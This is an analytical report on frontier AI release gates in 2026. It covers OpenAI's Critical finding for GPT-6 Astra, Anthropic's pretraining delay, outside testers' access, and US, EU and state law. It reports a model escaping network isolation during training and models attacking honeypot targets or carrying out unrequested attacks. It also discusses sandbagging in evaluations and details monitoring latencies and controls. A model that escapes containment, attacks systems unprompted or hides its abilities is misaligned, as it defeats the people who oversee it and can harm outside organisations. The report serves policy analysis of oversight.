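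The next incident at OpenAI happened during training on 20 September, when a model got past the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The figure of 80 is an allegation, and the incidents may vary widely in seriousness.

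Internal use creates a further risk because developers now rely on AI agents to build the next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher's use of these agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at customer prices. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was at least $23,000. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them. A model that misbehaved in such a job could damage the training of its successor without ever being released to customers.

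OpenAI's 2025 framework already applied to important agents that only staff would use, if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI also promised to test a version of a model partway through development if its forecasts suggested that the model might pose a severe risk before release. The strictest rule required OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No model had reached that threshold when OpenAI wrote the rule, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI had to apply it.

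### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

| Date | OpenAI's finding on cybersecurity | Effect on Astra and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses internal work that does not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Many Astra workloads remain on hold, as does OpenAI's largest planned training run |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | OpenAI restarts the large training run |
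| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI judges Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | OpenAI begins the release |

OpenAI announced its first finding a day after reaching it. The new security requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought and alerted security staff, who could interrupt risky activity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed work on a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

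On 18 August, the company described the requirements in more detail. It would run model-written code only in strongly isolated environments. It had designed its networks so that a single break-in would not give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. It was also investing in simulated attacks to test these barriers continuously.

In the new monitoring system, detectors inspected the model's internal activity for every token it produced and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning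 and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools.

In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed both the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which was still in effect. The longer hold mainly affected the models after Astra, since OpenAI said the larger runs were for future versions. According to the company, it restarted the main one on 28 August after putting the new requirements in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

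Four days after the restart, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical but ready for release. The company argued that its safeguards had to stop both malicious users and harmful actions the model took by itself. As evidence on malicious users, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and monitoring of suspicious accounts would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

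OpenAI used the honeypot test based on the Hugging Face incident as evidence of the model's own behaviour. Sol tried to attack the planted targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that its monitor for misaligned behaviour would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, especially during long agent runs.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI maintains that it followed its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's safety and security leaders told reporters they had followed the procedure for a Critical model.

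The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. On 18 August, it said that some of the model's training and evaluation already met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads were still on hold. Anyone who read the rule as requiring all development to stop would conclude that OpenAI broke it.

The argument that OpenAI never triggered the rule is weak. It relies on the rule applying only to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had until it had safeguards it considered sufficient. By that reasoning, a developer could avoid every halt by delaying the official finding until its safeguards were ready. The argument also fits badly with OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, and with the framework's requirement for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI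 only forecasts will reach Critical.

A better defence is that the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, so work that met the new specification could continue. On this interpretation, the company did roughly what it had promised, because it named its first controls within a day and stopped the work that did not meet them.

A complete halt would also have delayed safety and alignment work. The tests that established that Astra was Critical required running the model, as did research on making it safer. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

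OpenAI wrote the specification while it was deciding what to do with Astra. In 2025, it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it released Astra under the old version. In its announcements, OpenAI described many safeguards but not how effective each one had to be to meet a Critical standard. It could therefore set the standard and decide whether Astra met it, less than four weeks after the first warning.

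The rule still led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release and to rebuild some of its research systems. But the rule appeared to require a full stop, and OpenAI paused only some of the work. The company could also resume training more capable successors before it announced its finding about Astra. Bonta more broadly accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The August delays are some evidence against that charge, while the lack of monitoring in July supports it.

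The September incident also showed the weakness of a rule that lets training resume once a company has specified its safeguards. It happened 33 days after OpenAI had described its stronger network isolation. Specified controls may still be incomplete or faulty when training resumes. A stricter rule would keep training halted until testers had tried and failed to defeat the finished controls.

### OpenAI's three-stage scheme

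On 18 November, OpenAI published a scheme that covers three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It uses four kinds of protection: alignment training, isolated environments called sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. All four can matter at any stage, but their relative importance changes as the model gains access to more systems and people.

| Stage | Evidence | Main protections |
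|---|---|---|
| Research | Signs of aligned behaviour throughout training, in structured safety documents | Sandboxes without live internet access, and a system for stopping models quickly |
| Internal deployment | Alignment tests and a safety review before staff begin using the model | Alignment, blocking safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | A further safety review, covering misuse as well as misalignment | Refusals, classifiers, account checks and monitoring of agents |

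OpenAI tries to limit what a model can reach during research, when the company knows least about how the model will behave. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. Staff can also use a system called Control Room to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own version.

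Thirty-five seconds is fast, but the count starts only after someone has decided to stop the model. Under the August targets, OpenAI could take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those targets still apply, a model could keep running for about an hour before anyone ordered it stopped. Shortening that hour would improve safety more than shortening the 35 seconds. The quickest solution is to block suspicious actions automatically and have staff review them afterwards, although this would interrupt more harmless work.

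OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A model can change a lot during a run, and a single check at the start would miss this. OpenAI says its staff track signs of misalignment from one training step to the next and use them to decide whether to continue or modify the run.

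These documents would ideally be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts it can yet match the rigour of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because models develop new abilities and behaviours as they improve. For now, the gate on training may therefore depend on an incomplete argument that OpenAI's own staff have judged good enough.

Isolation becomes much less useful once employees start using a model, because the model may need to browse the internet, read Slack messages, edit code and operate internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring to prevent it from evading restrictions or leaking sensitive information. The review before internal deployment is the most important of the scheme's new gates because, after it, the company replaces some of its most dependable protection with safeguards that it finds harder to measure.

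When OpenAI releases a model externally, it also has to protect against malicious users, as it did with Astra. Internal use should provide useful evidence for the external release decision, since staff will have used the model on real work. But staff are unlikely to try to misuse the model as criminals would, so its good behaviour inside the company cannot replace safeguard testing.

### Anthropic delays a training run

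On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying work on future models. Press reports differed on what the delay covered. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, described a delay to training.

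Amodei settles the question in his essay, where he says that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and longest part of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The confusion probably arose because Amodei also described two other delays, which Johnson quotes.

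| What Anthropic held back | What it wanted to improve first |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | Security for the weights, and alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Testing, monitoring and controls |

Anthropic therefore delayed models at all three stages in OpenAI's scheme. Scripps News notes that the company had still released updates to its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, so it had not paused all releases.

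Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The company is using the time to build computer systems that protect the weights from theft. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it has also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and safety work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

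A gate before pretraining differs from the one OpenAI applied to Astra because the model does not yet exist and cannot be tested. The developer has to forecast how capable the model will be and decide whether the company's precautions are ready. The forecast may be wrong, but the decision comes early enough to protect against theft or misbehaviour during training. Deciding early also avoids the temptation to explain away a bad test result after spending heavily on the model.

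Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders will be able to see whether training starts then, but Anthropic has not made it easy for them to judge whether it should. They would need to know what level of security and alignment would satisfy the company.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His critics want much more. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies both to improve their safety practices and to race towards superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes US congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei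 (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### A waiting period before internal use

Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule that bars its staff from using a new model to research the capabilities of later ones for the first 14 days after training. The rule is meant to prevent a cycle in which each model builds a better successor before people have had time to understand what has changed.

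Amodei wants the law to go further by requiring risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor. A 60-day wait would be more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

Researchers can keep using the old model during such a wait, so the amount of research they lose depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would let them work 10% faster, they would lose the equivalent of 1.4 days of research in a 14-day wait and 9 days in a 90-day wait. If it would double their speed, they would lose 14 and 90 days. The wait therefore slows research only a little when progress is gradual. It slows research most when a model could sharply accelerate it, which is also when people most need time to examine the model.

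A fixed period also reduces the pressure to rush the tests. If staff cannot use the model for two weeks anyway, testers have less reason to finish in three days. But waiting achieves little by itself. A developer would have to specify which tests it must complete, who reviews them and what result would extend the delay to turn the wait into a release gate for internal use.

Two weeks is long enough for automated tests and many cyber exercises, but not for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, whose sessions alone took eight weeks. Even 60 days would leave almost no time to recruit participants or analyse the results.

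It is also unclear when the period should begin. Developers often continue training a model after they have started using it, and each version could be more capable than the last. Restarting the period after every small change might mean staff never get to use an up-to-date model, but never restarting it would let a developer complete the wait with a weak version and then improve it greatly. One solution is to restart the period only after a set amount of further training or a large enough rise in test scores, although automated scores can miss important changes.

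A rule that covered all internal use would also delay alignment and security work, because alignment researchers need access to new models to study them, and security staff use them to find flaws in the company's own systems. Anthropic's wait, as La Nación describes it, applies only to capability research, so it appears to avoid most of this delay. However, the model can still cause harm in other internal jobs during the two weeks. A company could reduce that risk by giving a small group of staff access first, with limited permissions and close monitoring.

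A testing period before internal use would not have prevented the breaches at Hugging Face and the three organisations that Claude attacked, because those breaches happened during testing. More mandatory tests could increase the risk of such breaches if companies ran them in poorly isolated environments. Developers therefore need to check the test environment before they put a new model in it, and to assume when checking that the model is more capable than they forecast.

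## Outside testers and legal requirements

A developer that sets its own release gate can also waive it. Outside testers can at least check the evidence, and a law can force a company to gather evidence, publish it or hold a model back. The best-known testers are two government bodies, AISI in the UK and a small centre at the US Commerce Department, and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research. All four need developers' cooperation to see a model before release.

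### What testers receive

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but rarely enough to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

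Testers can be just as short of information. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. A tester with only that assurance cannot judge the quality of the company's tests. Developers have been more open about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and the US centre several versions of their classifiers, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses.

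Companies have reasons to limit outside testers' access. A tester who leaked a way around the classifiers would help attackers, and one who works for several developers might carry secrets between them. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for example by letting testers use tools that give deeper access to the model while its weights stay on the company's servers.

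The review relies on public information up to January 2026, so some testers may have had better access than it shows. Access has since improved. Apollo Research staff are to work inside OpenAI, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

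| Level | What testers can do with the model | What they learn about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and chain of thought, including with refusals and classifiers removed | Basic facts about training, safeguards and the company's own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it and see the probability it gives each possible next token | How the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days |
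| AL3 | Examine and change its internal activity | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help a novice fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus, and the model does badly on the test. At AL1, the tester can conclude only that these prompts and tools did not draw out the ability. A high score would have shown that the model had the ability, but a low score may be due to poor prompts and tools or to the model deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

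At AL2, the tester can fine-tune the model on correct examples and test it again. If the score stays low, hidden ability is less likely. Token probabilities also make rare answers easier to detect. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The tester can instead calculate the answer's probability from the probabilities of its tokens, but only for answers they think to check. The tester still cannot look inside the model for signs of ability that its answers don't show.

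An AL3 tester can look for those signs and compare the results with the company's full reports, but still cannot conclude that a real novice would fail in a laboratory. Charnock and colleagues also found no case of outside evaluators using this level of access on a closed model, so nobody knows how well the methods work on such models.

The researchers suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large improvements and AL3 for cases such as when the decision to release depends on the results. A release gate makes the decision depend on the results, so most important launches would call for AL3. AL2 is a more realistic minimum for now, and the researchers think developers could already provide it safely.

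None of the four testers has the legal power to stop a release. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the companies can limit independent evaluators' access and skip their evaluations. A tester can warn the developer, or publish a worrying result if its agreement allows, but either may come too late to affect the release. For example, AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation appeared after the model's release.

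### What the law requires in December 2026

A duty to test, a duty to publish and a power to block release are separate legal provisions, and most current laws lack at least one of them.

| Law or order | Duty to test | Duty to publish or report | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | Mainly to the European Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval to launch |
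| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mostly indirect, through the company's own safety framework | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No approval needed before release |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | None | None | None |

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

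Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and says that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that gave testers only a week would need a good explanation. The Code is much less clear about how much access to the model testers should have. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum the Code allows, but acknowledge that others could interpret it differently.

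In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they know most about the technology. The evidence they disclose helps the government check their claims and write better rules later.

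This makes a voluntary framework legally binding, although the company still writes it. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one, so the law may discourage developers from making exact promises.

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the RAISE Act with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

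California has since passed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess models for safety. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Random Lengths News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both. In November, his advisers recommended making independent testing compulsory, so SB 813 evidently does not require every frontier developer to use these organisations.

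### The federal scheme in the United States

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. If a foreign body such as AISI counts as one of those partners, US agencies would see the model first, and AISI would have less time to test it unless the developer delayed the launch.

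The order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House finished the framework in August. It covers tests of models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government invites companies to take part but cannot compel them. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September also made only voluntary promises. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

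The government may have blocked more than the order suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, claimed in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In at least one case, Anthropic withdrew models from everyone rather than risk breaking a restriction that apparently concerned foreign users, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Institute for Law & AI criticised a federal decision, apparently the same one, for relying on legally doubtful powers and giving the company no due process. If these accounts are right, the United States has an informal release gate with no published standards or right of appeal.

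The federal testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is poorly equipped to run a formal release gate. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since. It has also stopped publishing its research.

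Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians alter or suppress findings. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. It would help if the centre resumed publishing, because outsiders could then notice any change in its conclusions that had no technical reason.

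### Proposals for a stronger gate

Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill would require transparency and independent assessments from developers that spend heavily on AI research. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, it would also create a public register of frontier developers and require a yearly check on whether auditors remain independent of the industry. Several proposals from the autumn go further or take a different approach.

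| Proposal | Who would test or review the model | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Registered evaluators | A court order that the Commerce Department requests |
| Amodei's outline, November | Government agencies or licensed third parties | A failed safety test, or progress that outpaces safeguards |
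| California's recommendations | Independent testers, using state standards | A state shutdown order in an emergency |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Not settled | An agreed limit on capability |

#### A 30-day review

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before releasing them or deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and launch plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the NSA.

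The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the EU Code's minimum. That is long enough for most cyber tests but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices. The review also focuses on weapons and hacking, so it might not have caught the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but it also means that a model could be released without a decision because the agency lacked staff. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law has the same weakness. It would require the Commerce Department's centre to evaluate a model before release, but the centre could not block the model, and the developer could launch it after the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic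 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the centre's capacity would limit how effective the requirement could be.

That capacity is small. If five developers each submitted four models a year, a centre with $10 million could spend at most $500,000 on each evaluation. A better default would be to limit release to vetted customers until the review is complete, so that a slow review does not lead to a full public launch.

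#### Anthropic's changing proposals

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

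Safety advocates objected strongly to the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports their two main criticisms. They said the bill would make dangerous models harder to block, and that it would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

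The first criticism is especially serious because developers who test for dangerous abilities in biology usually find that they "cannot rule out" such an ability, and that finding would rarely convince a court that mass deaths were imminent. The government might be able to meet the standard only after an attacker had started using the model. A court hearing gives the developer due process, but the bill could have kept the hearing and required less certainty about the danger.

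The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes much further than the October draft. He proposes compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block training or deployment when a model exceeds certain capability limits without matching improvements in safety. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would also let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum and keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. Licensing and stronger state laws address two of the objections to the draft. But the essay is an outline, and the strength of the gate will depend on the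 standard of proof for blocking a model.

#### California's recommendations

California's November recommendations cover training and development as well as deployment. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at each stage. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. In an emergency, it could order a company to shut down a model immediately, and companies would need verified shutdown plans.

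A shutdown order deals with dangers discovered after launch, but it does nothing about stolen or published weights. The recommendations are not yet law, and Congress may override them. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft bill, which Obernolte and Trahan circulated before the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden some state laws.

### OpenAI's shared limits and perplexity

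OpenAI wants developers to agree on common capability limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, builds on an essay from eight days earlier by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

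They propose measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token in a text. Testers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, reverse its sign, and average the results to get the log-perplexity. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 using natural logarithms, and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

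The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI published for its main dataset.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| A later model | About 0.76 | Began solving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | About 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected to gain further transformative abilities |

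Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for a release gate. Developers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to refuse questions or use tools, and it doesn't depend on a set of difficult tasks that models could eventually all solve. Pachocki also argues that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. But a perplexity score does not show which abilities a model has, so developers would still need tests of weapons uplift, hacking and behaviour.

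Pachocki acknowledges that the main difficulty is comparing laboratories, because they use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. A rival's model might do worse on that code simply because it had not been trained on OpenAI's style of programming.

Differences in how developers divide text into tokens make the comparison even less reliable. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 800. If one developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.64. On OpenAI's scale, the second model would appear to be past the range where the company expects transformative abilities, although the two are equally good. Measuring the loss per character solves this.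 Developers would still need a common text that none of their models had trained on, perhaps one that a neutral body kept secret.

Pachocki identified other weaknesses in a perplexity limit, according to Mint's *Explained*. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous system. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, and small improvements near it could bring large jumps in ability. A limit would therefore need regular revision and a second measure that covers reasoning and tools.

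Pachocki did not propose a figure for the first limit. OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. For now, this is one company's proposal for a voluntary agreement, which would not bind companies that refused to join.

### The case for and against a government gate

The argument for a government gate starts with the developer's conflict of interest. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground if they fail safety tests, and wants regulators to have similar powers over AI. A compulsory gate would also apply to the least careful company. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which common standards would reduce by making its rivals take the same precautions.

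A statute could also be fairer to developers than the present situation. If officials are already stopping releases informally, companies would benefit from published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

One objection is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. For this reason, the American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency a better starting point. Lawfare warns that definitions in current bills may not fit later models, and is also concerned about the burden on smaller companies. Legislators can reduce both problems by letting an agency update the tests and by applying the law only to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does.

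Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. A 30-day review would shorten a lead of several months only modestly, but repeated reviews of every small update could shorten it a lot. Amodei's response is to propose tighter export controls, so that American companies can be more careful without falling behind. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

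Political control is a more serious concern. An administration could use a gate to punish a company it disliked or approve a model from one it favoured, and secrecy about weapons tests would make this hard to detect. CAISI's recent history makes the danger plausible. An agency with protected funding, a fixed-term director and a duty to give its reasons to a court would be harder to misuse.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI testers often cannot say whether a high score means real danger. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have decades of crash data and well-established engineering standards. A government reviewer would face the same uncertainty as the developer, usually with less knowledge of the model. Official approval might also lead the public to trust a model more than the evidence justifies.

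That uncertainty is a reason to keep the gate narrow, but developers still shouldn't make every decision themselves. Someone has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear, and a government reviewer at least does not profit from the launch. The case for government review is strongest for the few models that may have reached the most dangerous thresholds, with reviewers given AL2 access or better and the power to require a restricted release. Ordinary updates could continue under rules like California's.

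## Pressures that make scores decisive

Time pressure, competition and the way committees work can all give a test score more weight in practice than developers claim for it. Developers seldom claim that a score can settle whether a model is safe, and OpenAI asks its reviewers to weigh scores against all the other evidence. But a company's reviewers have to decide by a deadline, using whatever evidence is ready, and a government reviewer would have to do the same.

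### Less time for slow evidence

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Press reports in April 2025 claimed that the company's safety testing had since shrunk from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In the framework it published that month, OpenAI said its releases had become more frequent because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training.

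Heidecke's answer is partly convincing. If a computer can do overnight what once took a team several weeks, a shorter period may allow just as much testing. But people still have to read strange transcripts and find out whether a low score came from a broken tool, and laboratory trials cannot be hurried much. If a developer allows two weeks for testing, it may base the release decision on automated scores simply because the slower evidence does not exist yet.

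It is hard to say how long testing takes now, because the available figures measure different things.

| Model | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training to release, 2022–23 | About seven months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Access for AISI and Apollo Research, 2025 | Less than a week |
| GPT-6 Astra | First warning that it might be Critical to release, 2026 | 27 days |

The 27-day figure for Astra is a poor measure of testing time because OpenAI had tested the model before the warning and spent part of that period building more secure environments.

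The time between releases can be shorter than a laboratory trial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. If Anthropic had started a trial like the one with 153 novices on the day it released Opus 5.5, the eight weeks of sessions would still have been under way when it released Mythos 5.2.

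Faster development makes test results go out of date sooner. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a month-long test falls about twice as far behind the newest model as it would have the year before.

### Competition for first place

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, the median leading model has stayed in first place for about seven weeks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 working days, or four calendar weeks, is appropriate for most outside evaluations. A developer that finished everything else before letting outside evaluators start would therefore lose more than half of a typical lead.

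The commercial cost may be smaller than this suggests, because not every customer switches whenever a new model comes first. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November* reports that Anthropic's existing investors did not expect slower releases to reduce its near-term earnings, since demand for its current models was strong. Developers still consider the cost important, which is one reason OpenAI has called for common standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

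Developers use general benchmarks to show customers that they are ahead. OpenAI published several scores when it launched GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) compares them with competitors' scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 94.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is much less than one question. That is too small to help anyone choose between the models, but a company can still use it to claim first place.

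In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 with a high position on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, but the version that earned the position was not the one Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised that version to appeal to voters. A month later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, as staff questioned whether it was enough of an improvement to justify a release.

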